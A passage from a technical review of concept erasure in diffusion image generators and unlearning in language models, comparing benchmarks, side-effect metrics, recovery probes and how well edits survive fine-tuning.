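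Styles are harder to classify than objects. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The benchmark gives it three images of the concept from the unedited diffusion model and prompts it to reason about whether a new image contains the same concept. In the paper's checks, it was right 82.5% of the time on artistic styles and 83.2% on Disney characters. After some edits, it detected the erased character in only about 3% of images, so it evidently raises few false alarms. Its mistakes are probably mostly missed characters, which would mean that erased characters appear somewhat more often than the measured rates suggest.

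Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, deal with this problem by building a dataset of stylised pictures, each labelled by style and object. They fine-tune both Stable Diffusion and the classifiers used to evaluate it on this dataset, so that both learn the same styles. However, the scores then describe the fine-tuned generator, which may respond to an edit differently from the released one.

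For nudity and violence, testers use content detectors such as NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and Q16, which flags inappropriate images more broadly. These tests need prompts that produce such content in the unedited model, and I2P, the usual prompt collection, often fails to produce it. Moon and colleagues note that NudeNet gives only 2.8% of I2P images a nudity probability above 50%, and that Q16 flags 37.2%. Their own prompts produced unsafe content in 64.7% of the unedited model's images, compared with 33.9% for I2P.

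The measured effect of erasure can also depend on the detector. On I2P, Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 49% fewer images after UCE. Moon's group, using Q16, found slightly more unsafe images after UCE (35.6%) than before. These results can both be right, because Q16 may flag an image even when everyone in it is clothed, and Moon's group also erased other kinds of unsafe content.

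### What else changed?

Most papers check for side effects with ordinary captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs and descriptions, and report a CLIP score, an FID and sometimes LPIPS.

As in the tracing experiments, the CLIP score can stay fairly high when one important thing is missing from the image. In an example from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, after MACE erased "cat", a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the landscape without the tiger. The mountains and the blue sky still matched the prompt. EraseBench therefore adds a measure based on a vision-language model's answers to separate questions, such as whether the image contains a tiger.

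FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, so it doesn't measure whether a particular prompt still works. It can improve even when the model has changed a lot. In Gandikota and colleagues' nudity tests, ESD-u had a slightly better FID against real photographs (14.16) than the unedited model (14.49). But when they compared ESD-u's images with the unedited model's, its FID was the worst of the three methods tested, at 3.73, compared with 1.82 for UCE.

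LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two images using features computed by a neural network. The tester gives the edited and unedited models the same prompt and seed, and a score of 0 means the two images are identical. LPIPS detects changes that averages miss, but it doesn't measure whether a change made the image worse, so a different but equally good picture of a dog can score as high as a picture of a dog with five legs.

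A large distance counts as success for an erased concept, so *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats a high LPIPS as good for erased styles and a low one as good for the styles that should stay. Because a ruined image would also have a high LPIPS, the paper measures how attractive the images are as well.

### How many artists can UCE erase?

Gandikota and colleagues used all three measures to test how many artists UCE can erase at once. They took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. The table shows the effect on images generated from ordinary COCO captions.

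| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower means less change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 14.30 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

By CLIP score and FID, the model is nearly intact after 100 erasures and broken after 500. But at 100 erasures LPIPS had already reached 0.30, almost two-thirds of its value at 1,000, whereas FID had made less than 1% of its eventual rise. So after 100 erasures, the same caption and seed produced a noticeably different picture, though it usually still fitted the caption and the set as a whole looked about as realistic as before.

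Whether this is damage depends on the user. Someone who wants any picture of a dog on a beach may not mind, but someone who saved a prompt and seed to reproduce a particular picture can no longer do so. An average LPIPS of 0.30 also doesn't show whether every image changed moderately or some changed drastically.

The experiment doesn't show exactly where the collapse occurs, because it included no tests between 100 and 500 erasures. It also changes two things at once, because each artist added to the erase list is removed from the preserve list. At 1,000 erasures the preserve list is empty, so the last row doesn't show what UCE could do with 1,000 erasures and good protection. Few COCO captions mention painters, so the table provides little evidence about whether the styles meant to be preserved survived.

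### Testing many concepts and methods

*UnlearnCanvas* separates side effects on concepts of the same kind as the erased one from side effects on concepts of a different kind. If an edit erases a painting style, unlearning accuracy measures how often a classifier no longer finds that style when the prompt asks for it. In-domain retain accuracy measures how often other styles still come out correctly, and cross-domain retain accuracy measures the same for objects. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods this way and also tried harder requests, such as erasing a style only in combination with a particular object, or erasing several concepts one after another.

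The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, or HUB, covers ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten copyrighted characters and three kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, Moon and colleagues had a language model write about 10,000 prompts. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector still found the erased concept. The last column gives the percentage in which it recognised similar concepts that should not have been erased.

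| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 50.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 13.1 |
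| Receler | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 | 30.6 |

None of the methods can reliably erase unsafe content, although all of them can erase celebrities. Moon and colleagues suggest that this may be because too many different words lead to unsafe content, which fits what Xiong and colleagues found when they tried to erase nudity with EMCID.

Moon's group also ranked the methods on each of nine measures, including speed, and averaged the ranks. UCE came first, with an average rank of 2.8, even though it barely reduced unsafe content. The average rank is therefore a poor way to choose a method, for example when the goal is to remove nudity.

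### Damage to similar concepts

For similar concepts, Moon and colleagues used the 100 words from WordNet, a lexical database of English, whose CLIP vectors lay closest to that of the erased concept, and generated ten images of each. FID on COCO captions reveals little about damage to these similar concepts. After MACE erased celebrities, its FID was 12.98, slightly better than the unedited model's 13.20, but the share of images that showed the similar concept fell from 48.2% to 24.1%.

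Erasing Pikachu, for example, reduced the number of recognisable bananas from eight in ten images before editing to six after UCE, four after MACE and one after Receler. The banana in MACE's sample image had also lost its normal colour. With ten images per word, a difference of one or two may be chance, but a drop from eight to one probably isn't.

The words closest to "nudity" probably include near-synonyms, in which case a method would lose points for removing what it should. EraseBench avoids this by listing synonyms and similar concepts separately. If "cat" is erased, for example, "kitten" should disappear too, but "tiger" should stay. The table gives the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which CLIP recognised the concept in the prompt, averaged over ten objects and 15 artists. AdvUnlearn, which this report has not yet covered, trains against prompts designed to bring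 the concept back.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

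Erasing an artist does more damage to similar artists' styles than erasing an object does to similar objects. Receler erases artists most thoroughly, but it also removes about two-thirds of the recognisable images in similar artists' styles. UCE does the least damage, no doubt partly because it often fails to erase the object.

Even UCE's 82.7% for similar objects slightly overstates how well it preserves them, because CLIP can recognise a tiger whose legs are in the wrong place. *Erasing More Than Intended?* also reports scores from a model trained on human ratings to spot visual flaws, where higher means fewer flaws. After UCE erased "cat", the score for related images fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that UCE should have left unchanged. They tended to find the unedited model's images better and less distorted, but saw less difference in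 how well the images matched the text.

Adding similar concepts to the list of things to preserve protects them only partly and weakens the erasure. As tigers and panthers were added to the list, their images improved but kept some distortions, and cats, the erased concept, gradually reappeared. One would expect this from UCE's least-squares formula, because preserving a vector close to the erased one also limits how much the erased one can change.

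*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports much heavier losses. Its benchmark, SEE, has 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP recognised concepts that should have survived erasure in 92% of the unedited model's images, but in only 67% after UCE and between 53% and 58% after the other five methods.

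This is hard to reconcile with EraseBench, where UCE lost only about two points on similar objects. SEE's average also includes unrelated objects, which should make the loss smaller. SEE uses more complicated prompts and sometimes erases combinations such as "blue couch", which may explain part of the gap. I put more weight on a comparison within SEE, where every method did more damage to concepts closer to the erased one.

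A concept's similarity to the erased one may not fully explain how much it is damaged. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, object that earlier work tested only a few concepts, chosen on the assumption that damage increases with similarity, and measured similarity with a pretrained model that has its own biases. They propose erasing every concept in a set separately and generating images of all the others each time, so that no one has to guess beforehand which concepts will be damaged. In one of their examples, erasing George W. Bush also changed the images of Tony Blair but not those of Arnold Schwarzenegger.

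### Synonyms and subtypes that survive

Erasure can also be less effective when prompts use synonyms or are translated. In EraseBench, UCE left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of images when the prompt named it and in 68.3% when the prompt used a synonym. All the other methods also did worse on synonyms. In HUB, Concept Ablation left celebrities recognisable in 2.2% of images for English prompts, but in 12.8% when Moon and colleagues translated the prompts into five other European languages.

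Subtypes of an erased concept survive even more often. Saha and colleagues erased broad categories such as "vehicle" and then asked for members, such as a car or a red car. CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the images, depending on the method, compared with 96% before the edit. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80% for all six methods. Kitchen and indoor objects disappeared more often, but at least 57% of the images still showed them.

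Someone who asks for a model without vehicles presumably wants cars removed too. None of these methods removes them when given only the category's name, so the editor has to list the category's members. The numbers above are less alarming if the edit was only meant to change what the word "vehicle" produces.

For a single object such as a couch, Saha's group erased the 63 variants with different sizes, colours and materials. Erasing them one after another removed couches more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. That comparison covers only the erased object, and 63 successive edits could easily have damaged other images.

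### Attributes that move to other objects

Saha and colleagues also tested whether erasing an object causes its adjective to be applied to another object in the image. After erasing "couch", for example, they used two-object prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". According to CLIP, the adjective also applied to the other object in 35% of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 52% after erasure with UCE and between 57% and 61% with the other methods. In one example, an edit removed a wooden bench and the bird beside it turned into wood.

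The models' attention maps suggest how this happens. In the bench example, the attention for "wooden" fell on the bench before the edit and on the bird afterward. But the prompt still contains "wooden" and the picture no longer contains a bench, which leaves only the bird for the word to describe. To find out how much of the effect comes from erasure itself, one could give the unedited model a prompt with the adjective but without its noun. If it also drew a wooden bird, the leak would mostly reflect how diffusion models handle a stray adjective.

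### Preservation in recent work

The best recent results on preserving concepts similar to the erased one come from methods that steer generation without changing weights. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE had an FID of 4.4 on Mickey Mouse (lower is better), compared with 38 for Concept Ablation and 118 for MACE. On dogs, the figures were 2.0, 28 and 43. FID was apparently measured against the unedited model's own images. When the team erased Van Gogh, CARE did better than AdaVD on Picasso (5.9 against 6.8), Monet and Caravaggio, but slightly worse on Andy Warhol.

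Upman's group took the other methods' scores from AdaVD's evaluation instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4 and 118 is large enough to be meaningful. OCE, which does change the weights, kept 94% of other celebrities recognisable after erasing 100, in its developers' own tests on the same base model.

Li and colleagues, who developed TICoE, argue that COCO captions are poorly suited to testing for side effects because most of them have little to do with the erased concept. They propose a measure called Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation, which tests whether the model can still draw things that resemble the erased concept in shape or context. For example, a model should still be able to draw cameras after guns are erased.

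There is less evidence from newer generators. Saha and colleagues found similar side effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but these models are closely related to 1.4. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* also tests SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and reports good results, but it measures preservation on those models with FID, which can miss damage to concepts similar to the erased one.

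In September 2026, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues released *eval-unlearn*, software that runs twelve erasure methods through the same nine measures. This should make results easier to compare, since the papers otherwise use different prompts, settings and detectors. But it too is built around Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its developers list SDXL as future work.

### What counts as forgetting in a language model

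Removing knowledge from language models is called unlearning, and some unlearning benchmarks have a clearer standard of success. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make them forget some of those authors. The models could have learned about these authors only from this data, so the researchers could train a reference model on the remaining authors alone. Unlearning succeeds if the edited model's answers about the forgotten authors are statistically indistinguishable from the reference model's. To test what the edited model retained, they asked it about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

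*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter books to test whether the model can still reproduce passages or answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. Its test of retained knowledge is demanding because a model made to forget the Harry Potter books should still retain the information in a fan wiki about them, which is harder than retaining unrelated facts.

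Sometimes no reference model is practical. *WMDP* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test models for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With four options, a model that has forgotten all of this knowledge should score about 25%. The paper also tests whether models keep their general knowledge and conversational fluency. Its unlearning method mostly preserved both, but it lowered scores on ordinary questions about virology and computer security, much as erasing one artist's style from an image model damages similar artists' styles.

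Erasing nudity from an image model resembles the unlearning task in WMDP, since the aim is to remove an ability that no single set of training examples defines. Erasing an artist could be tested as in TOFU, by comparing the edited model with one that never saw the artist's work. A Stable Diffusion model trained from scratch without Van Gogh's work would show what the edited model should produce for "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but training one for every artist would cost far too much. UnlearnCanvas already fine-tunes its generator on a known set of styles, so a tester could fine-tune a second copy with one style left out and compare the edited model with that copy.

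## Tests of whether an erased concept remains in the model

A model that no longer draws a church for the prompt "church" may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the link between the word and the picture. Testing with ordinary prompts doesn't distinguish these cases, because both produce a picture without a church. The difference matters most when the weights are public, since other people can give the model inputs its owner never tested, or train it further.

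### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues call the two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit changes where the prompt steers the model, so the word "church" no longer produces pictures of churches, though the model can still make them. In removal, the edit makes pictures of churches unlikely whatever the input. In the notation used earlier for ESD, avoidance lowers P(x | "church") for a church picture x, while removal lowers P(x | c) for every condition c.

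If an edit has only made the model avoid generating churches, another input should still produce one, such as an unusual prompt, part of a church picture or a different path through the denoising steps. If the edit has removed the concept, none of these should work.

The two also predict different replacements. If the model avoids churches, the word "church" gives it no useful direction, so its pictures for that word should vary widely, like pictures made without a prompt. If churches have been removed, the word still steers the model towards them, so it should produce something similar that it can still draw. Removal should also damage similar concepts more than avoidance does.

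### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu's team tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three artists' styles and ten objects, including churches and golf balls. They compared UCE, both versions of ESD, task vectors and gradient ascent with STEREO and RECE, two methods built to resist recovery. STEREO trains against inputs that bring the concept back, and RECE repeats a closed-form edit on such inputs.

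The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. It omits styles, which the classifier didn't cover. A "searched input" is one that an automated search found for that edited model. In the "added noise" test, the testers added random noise to the image after each denoising step. In the two "takeover" tests, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model runs the rest. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised objects that the edit should not have affected.

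| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Added noise | Takeover after 5 steps | Takeover after 10 steps | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
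| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when tested with ordinary prompts. With searched inputs, UCE scored 71.2%, close to the unedited model's 78% in the takeover tests, so the edit had left most of the ability in place. Gradient ascent stayed at 0.6%, but it badly damaged the model's ability to generate other objects, and the classifier recognised only 52.2% of them.

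General damage to the model can't fully explain the results of gradient ascent, because the model still drew about half of the other objects recognisably but almost never the erased one. The scores may be a little unfair to ESD, because Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps, whereas its developers used 1,000.

The replacements also fit the predictions. As the edits grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on a single replacement for each erased concept, while both versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. This is weaker evidence than the table's results, because a method that only avoids a concept can also produce a consistent replacement.

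### Where the probes disagree

The first automated search brought the erased object back in 58.2% of RECE's images, but a second did so in only 7.2%, about the same as for gradient ascent (6.5%). A tester who used only the second search would have judged RECE nearly as thorough as gradient ascent. STEREO kept the object erased under most of the probes, but the object returned when STEREO took over generation after ten steps. In some cases, added noise brought a church back after both searches had failed.

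The added-noise figures are hard to interpret because the testers made 24 versions of each picture and used CLIP to choose the one closest to the erased concept. Extra attempts raise the score even if the noise does nothing. If ESD-u drew the object in 1% of independent attempts, at least one of 24 attempts would succeed about 21% of the time, not far below the 27.7% in the table. A fair control would choose the best of 24 images generated without the added noise.

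Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that added noise can bring the concept back if the model retains traces of it. They show only that the probability is above zero. Since Gaussian noise can take any value, nearly every picture has some positive probability, even from a model that never learned the concept. The argument therefore can't be used to distinguish avoidance from removal, so that distinction has to rest on the measured rates.

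### Probes that supply part of the picture

In the inpainting probe, the tester covers the centre of a church picture and the edited model fills the gap. The gap takes up only 19% of the picture, so a classifier can often recognise the church from the uncovered part. The classifier recognised a church in 62% to 69% of the edited models' pictures, compared with 77.7% of the unedited model's, but these rates are little evidence of whether the edited models retained the concept.

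The CLIP score inside the gap is more useful. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. On this measure, ESD-u appears to erase more thoroughly than gradient ascent, the reverse of the result with searched inputs. The model edited with task vectors had resisted those inputs, but it filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Scores vary by two or three points within each method, so the smaller differences between methods mean little. A model can also extend a wall or a brushstroke from the edge of the gap without retaining the concept of a church.

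The takeover tests are somewhat better evidence. After five of 50 steps the picture is still mostly noise, and the model edited by gradient ascent serves as a partial control. It started from the same kind of unfinished picture and almost never completed the object, so the models that did complete it must have contributed something. The gradient-ascent model also draws other objects badly, so it would help to know how often it can finish a picture of an object the edit was not meant to erase.

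In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) go further by starting from a complete image of the erased concept. They work backwards from that image to starting noise from which the edited model reproduces it, then measure how likely that noise is. They reason that if the model has forgotten churches, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of one.

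They express the likelihood as a relative distance:

relative distance = D(erased, random) / D(ordinary, random)

Here D measures how far the likelihoods of a set of starting grids are from those of random noise. The numerator uses grids for pictures of the erased concept, and the denominator uses grids for ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the two sets of grids are about equally close to random noise by this measure, and a high ratio suggests that the model has forgotten the concept.

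Across nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the highest value was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate clear separation with a made-up example that has a value of 43. Many methods scored about the same as the unedited model. The reconstructions were also good, scoring at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 6% of the brightness range. For each picture in a further test, the researchers found at least ten clearly different starting grids that reproduced it.

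### What such a reconstruction proves

Under a standard normal distribution, the likelihood of a grid depends only on the sum of its squared entries. A grid could therefore contain a faint outline of a church and still count as likely if that sum were the right size. A user who samples noise at random has practically no chance of getting that grid, so the result doesn't mean that the edited model will often generate churches by accident.

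It isn't clear that the result shows memory either. In their discussion of limitations, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them, and had a model with the church concept erased reproduce the shuffled picture. When they put the reproduction's squares back in order, its CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, although a classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Presumably no model has learned the concept of a shuffled church, so much of what this model reproduced must have come from information in the starting noise.

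They reply that the probe still distinguishes the intact church from the shuffled one. For the 16,384 numbers in a starting grid, random noise has a negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, give or take 90. The grid for the intact church scored about 23,050, while the grid for the shuffled one scored about 23,890, far outside the normal range. The shuffled picture was also reproduced poorly, at 15 decibels. This defence is reasonable, but it shows only that the probe responds to how natural a picture looks. A picture of a church consists of walls, windows and sky, and a model could have learned all of these without seeing a church.

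The probe lacks a comparison with a model trained without images of churches, like the reference models in the TOFU benchmark for language models. If that model also reproduced the picture from likely noise, the probe would be measuring general drawing ability. Without this comparison, failure is more informative than success, because a model that draws other things well but can't complete a church when given most of one has probably lost some of its ability to draw churches.

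### Training the concept back in

Another test is to train the edited model further. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that objects erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE and ESD returned in high quality after light fine-tuning. It concludes that these edits often change only surface behaviour.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measures how quickly further training restores Van Gogh's style after it has been erased. The experimenters froze each erased model, added small LoRA modules and trained those on Van Gogh pictures for 100 steps, with one picture per step. Afterwards, the style was still absent from only 1.5% to 18.5% of images for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. AdvUnlearn resisted the training much better, with the share of images without the style falling from 92% to 72.5%. For CeFlune, the paper's own method,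 that share fell from 99% to zero. The paper points out that quick restoration may be useful if the requirement to erase a concept changes, but it is a weakness in a method meant to erase concepts robustly.

Like the reconstructions, these experiments don't prove that the erased style remained in the model, because pictures of Van Gogh's work could also teach his style to a model that had never learned it. A hundred pictures is very little training data, so the style more plausibly remained, but settling the question would again require a model trained without his work.

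*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) argues that erased concepts can be recovered because they were defined too narrowly. It proposes erasing a concept through many varied prompts instead of one keyword, and reports that this makes nudity and the video-game character Mario much harder to recover.

### Whether edits survive ordinary fine-tuning

People also fine-tune edited models for reasons other than undoing the edit, such as teaching the model an animation style. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the edit. They fine-tuned edited models on 1,220 captioned pictures from the manga series *Naruto* by training all the weights, with LoRA, or with DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. They also used DreamBooth to teach an edited model new objects and pets.

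They conclude that edits generally fail to persist, but the evidence differs between kinds of edit. For unsafe content, they tested 50 prompts from I2P. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 10 unsafe images before the UCE edit and 2 after it. Fine-tuning the edited model raised the number to 8 with full training, 11 with LoRA and 5 with DoRA.

However, a safety filter blacked out some images before anyone could judge them, and it blocked fewer after fine-tuning. The table adds these together, assuming the filter was right.

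| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Judged unsafe | Blocked by the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| After UCE | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 5 | 0 | 5 |

By this count, only LoRA clearly undid much of the edit. In FLUX.1 schnell, where the filter blocked no images, UCE cut the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised it to 7. This is a clearer loss of the edit's effect, though the sample is still small.

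The results on gender balance are weaker. He and colleagues report that every kind of fine-tuning degraded UCE's edits, but they measured the absolute change, so an improvement counted as damage. Their largest "degradation", for teachers after LoRA, was a fall in bias from 0.53 to 0.24. Average bias was 0.55 after editing and 0.49 after LoRA, so the model had become slightly more balanced. With 30 images per profession, chance can move a score of 0.55 by about 0.15.

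DreamBooth appeared to preserve edits best, with an average change of 0.057. In this study it trained only a new token and froze all other weights, so prompts without that token should have been unaffected, and the 0.057 is probably sampling error.

Role and appearance edits made with ReFACT mostly survived fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their efficacy was 82% to 84% after LoRA and 75% to 82% after DoRA, compared with the 93% that ReFACT's developers had measured on the same dataset without fine-tuning. On SDXL, efficacy was below 50% in every test, but ReFACT had worked poorly on that model even before fine-tuning.

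He et al. recommend UCE to anyone who wants an edit to last. Their tests don't support ranking it above ReFACT, because they used UCE for gender balance and unsafe content and ReFACT for roles and appearances. It is also unclear which part of the model they trained after editing. According to the main text, LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder, which contains ReFACT's edit but not UCE's. According to an appendix, the text encoder stayed frozen. A fair comparison would make the same edit with both methods and then train the same weights.

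### Edited facts in language models

The evidence from language models is broader. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The durability of edits varied widely. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, 93.2% of answers on zsRE were correct. LoRA training on unrelated reasoning questions reduced this to 50.5%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 24.4%. But full fine-tuning barely changed the results of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, with 99.1% correct before and 98.7% after.

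AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a drawback of the null-space projection. AlphaEdit stores new facts in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite those directions without raising its own loss. SPEED relies on the same projection, so its edits would be worth testing for this weakness.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in pretraining. In GPT-2 XL, about 80% of the pretrained facts remained after editing, and about 80% remained after fine-tuning. The model usually retained edited facts less well, even though it had been more confident about them. The exception was facts edited with MALMEN, a method that uses a second network to compute the edit. These lasted about as well as pretrained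 facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning.

When a model loses an edited fact, the original doesn't necessarily return. In one example, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.99. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated text, its top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when an answer edited from Paris to Philadelphia later became London. These edits had apparently damaged the old associations as well as adding new ones. A model owner therefore can't count on fine-tuning to restore the original answer after a malicious edit.

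Freezing some layers protected edits in one paper but not in the other. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones when they trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48. In Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers and trained all the others, and success on 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72%. When they trained every layer, it was 98%. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues also trained layers close to the edit, which supply its inputs or use its outputs.

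### Unlearned facts in language models

Deliberately unlearned facts are easier to recover. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method it tested on knowledge from pretraining. These methods included gradient ascent, which came closest to removing concepts in the image tests. Side effects may explain the difference. The 88% applies to unlearning that left the model's other abilities largely intact, whereas gradient ascent in Stable Diffusion had ruined the model's images of a large share of the other objects.

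Later work supports the view that much unlearning is avoidance:

- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal vectors before and after unlearning. They barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that, so the model still processed the sensitive input in much the same way until late in the computation.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data, with none of the forgotten examples in it, tends to bring forgotten content back. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the Van Gogh experiment, because the new data doesn't contain what returns.
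- *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often work out a forgotten fact from related facts it still knows. Its remedy is to unlearn some of those supporting facts too.

### When avoidance is enough

Removal would be a mistake for many edits. Edits that make roses blue by default or give William his father's old title should change only what the model generates for a phrase, which is avoidance by definition.

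Avoidance may also be enough for an erased style on a hosted service, where users can type prompts but can't change the weights or the starting noise. In that case, UCE's score of 75.0% on other objects is a strong reason to prefer it to gradient ascent. The owner would still need to test unusual prompts, since users can type those.

Someone who erases nudity from a model and then publishes the weights needs something close to removal, but it isn't obvious how much to remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase related styles such as Edvard Munch's, and they note that current methods can't control this precisely. The methods that came closest to removal in their tests would probably also damage Munch's style the most.

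## Experiments that carry editing methods between text and images

If an editing method works in both a language model and an image generator, its success can't depend on something that only one of them has. Researchers have transferred methods in both directions several times, but most of these transfers also changed the task, the data or the network, which makes it harder to tell why a method worked or failed in its new setting.

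### From pictures to sentences and back

The algebra behind ROME came from work by David Bau and others on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, with no prompt and no denoising steps. During training, it learns rules about what belongs where, such as lamps standing on tables. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) describes how to add, remove or alter one such rule while changing the others as little as possible.

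The method treats a layer of the generator as a memory that maps keys to values. A key describes the features at one place in the picture, and its value determines what the generator draws there. Changing a rule means giving one key a new value. For a linear layer, this problem has an exact solution, which ROME uses. The generator's convolutional layers are nonlinear, so Bau's group used constrained optimisation to extend the idea to them. Their edit was therefore a forerunner of the closed-form edits but not strictly closed-form itself.

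ROME, which Bau co-wrote two years later, applied the idea to language models. TIME and ReFACT brought it back to images in 2023, and Yonatan Belinkov, another of ROME's authors, co-wrote both papers. The algebra hardly changed, but the keys represented locations in an image in the GAN, subjects of sentences in ROME, and words of a prompt in TIME. ReFACT also needed a new way to find the value, because CLIP doesn't predict the next word.

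This history shows that the same algebra works on both text and image models, but not that the models store knowledge in the same way, because the formula can change a matrix whether or not it held the old association.

### Turning off the lamps

In talks, Bau sometimes uses the example of an ordinary bedroom picture with the lamps off, which was easier to produce by making a change inside a model than by writing a prompt. Prompts such as "a bedroom with unlit lamps" worked badly in DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model from 2022. In one informal trial of three wordings, only one came close, and it darkened the whole room. Captions apparently seldom mention that a lamp is off.

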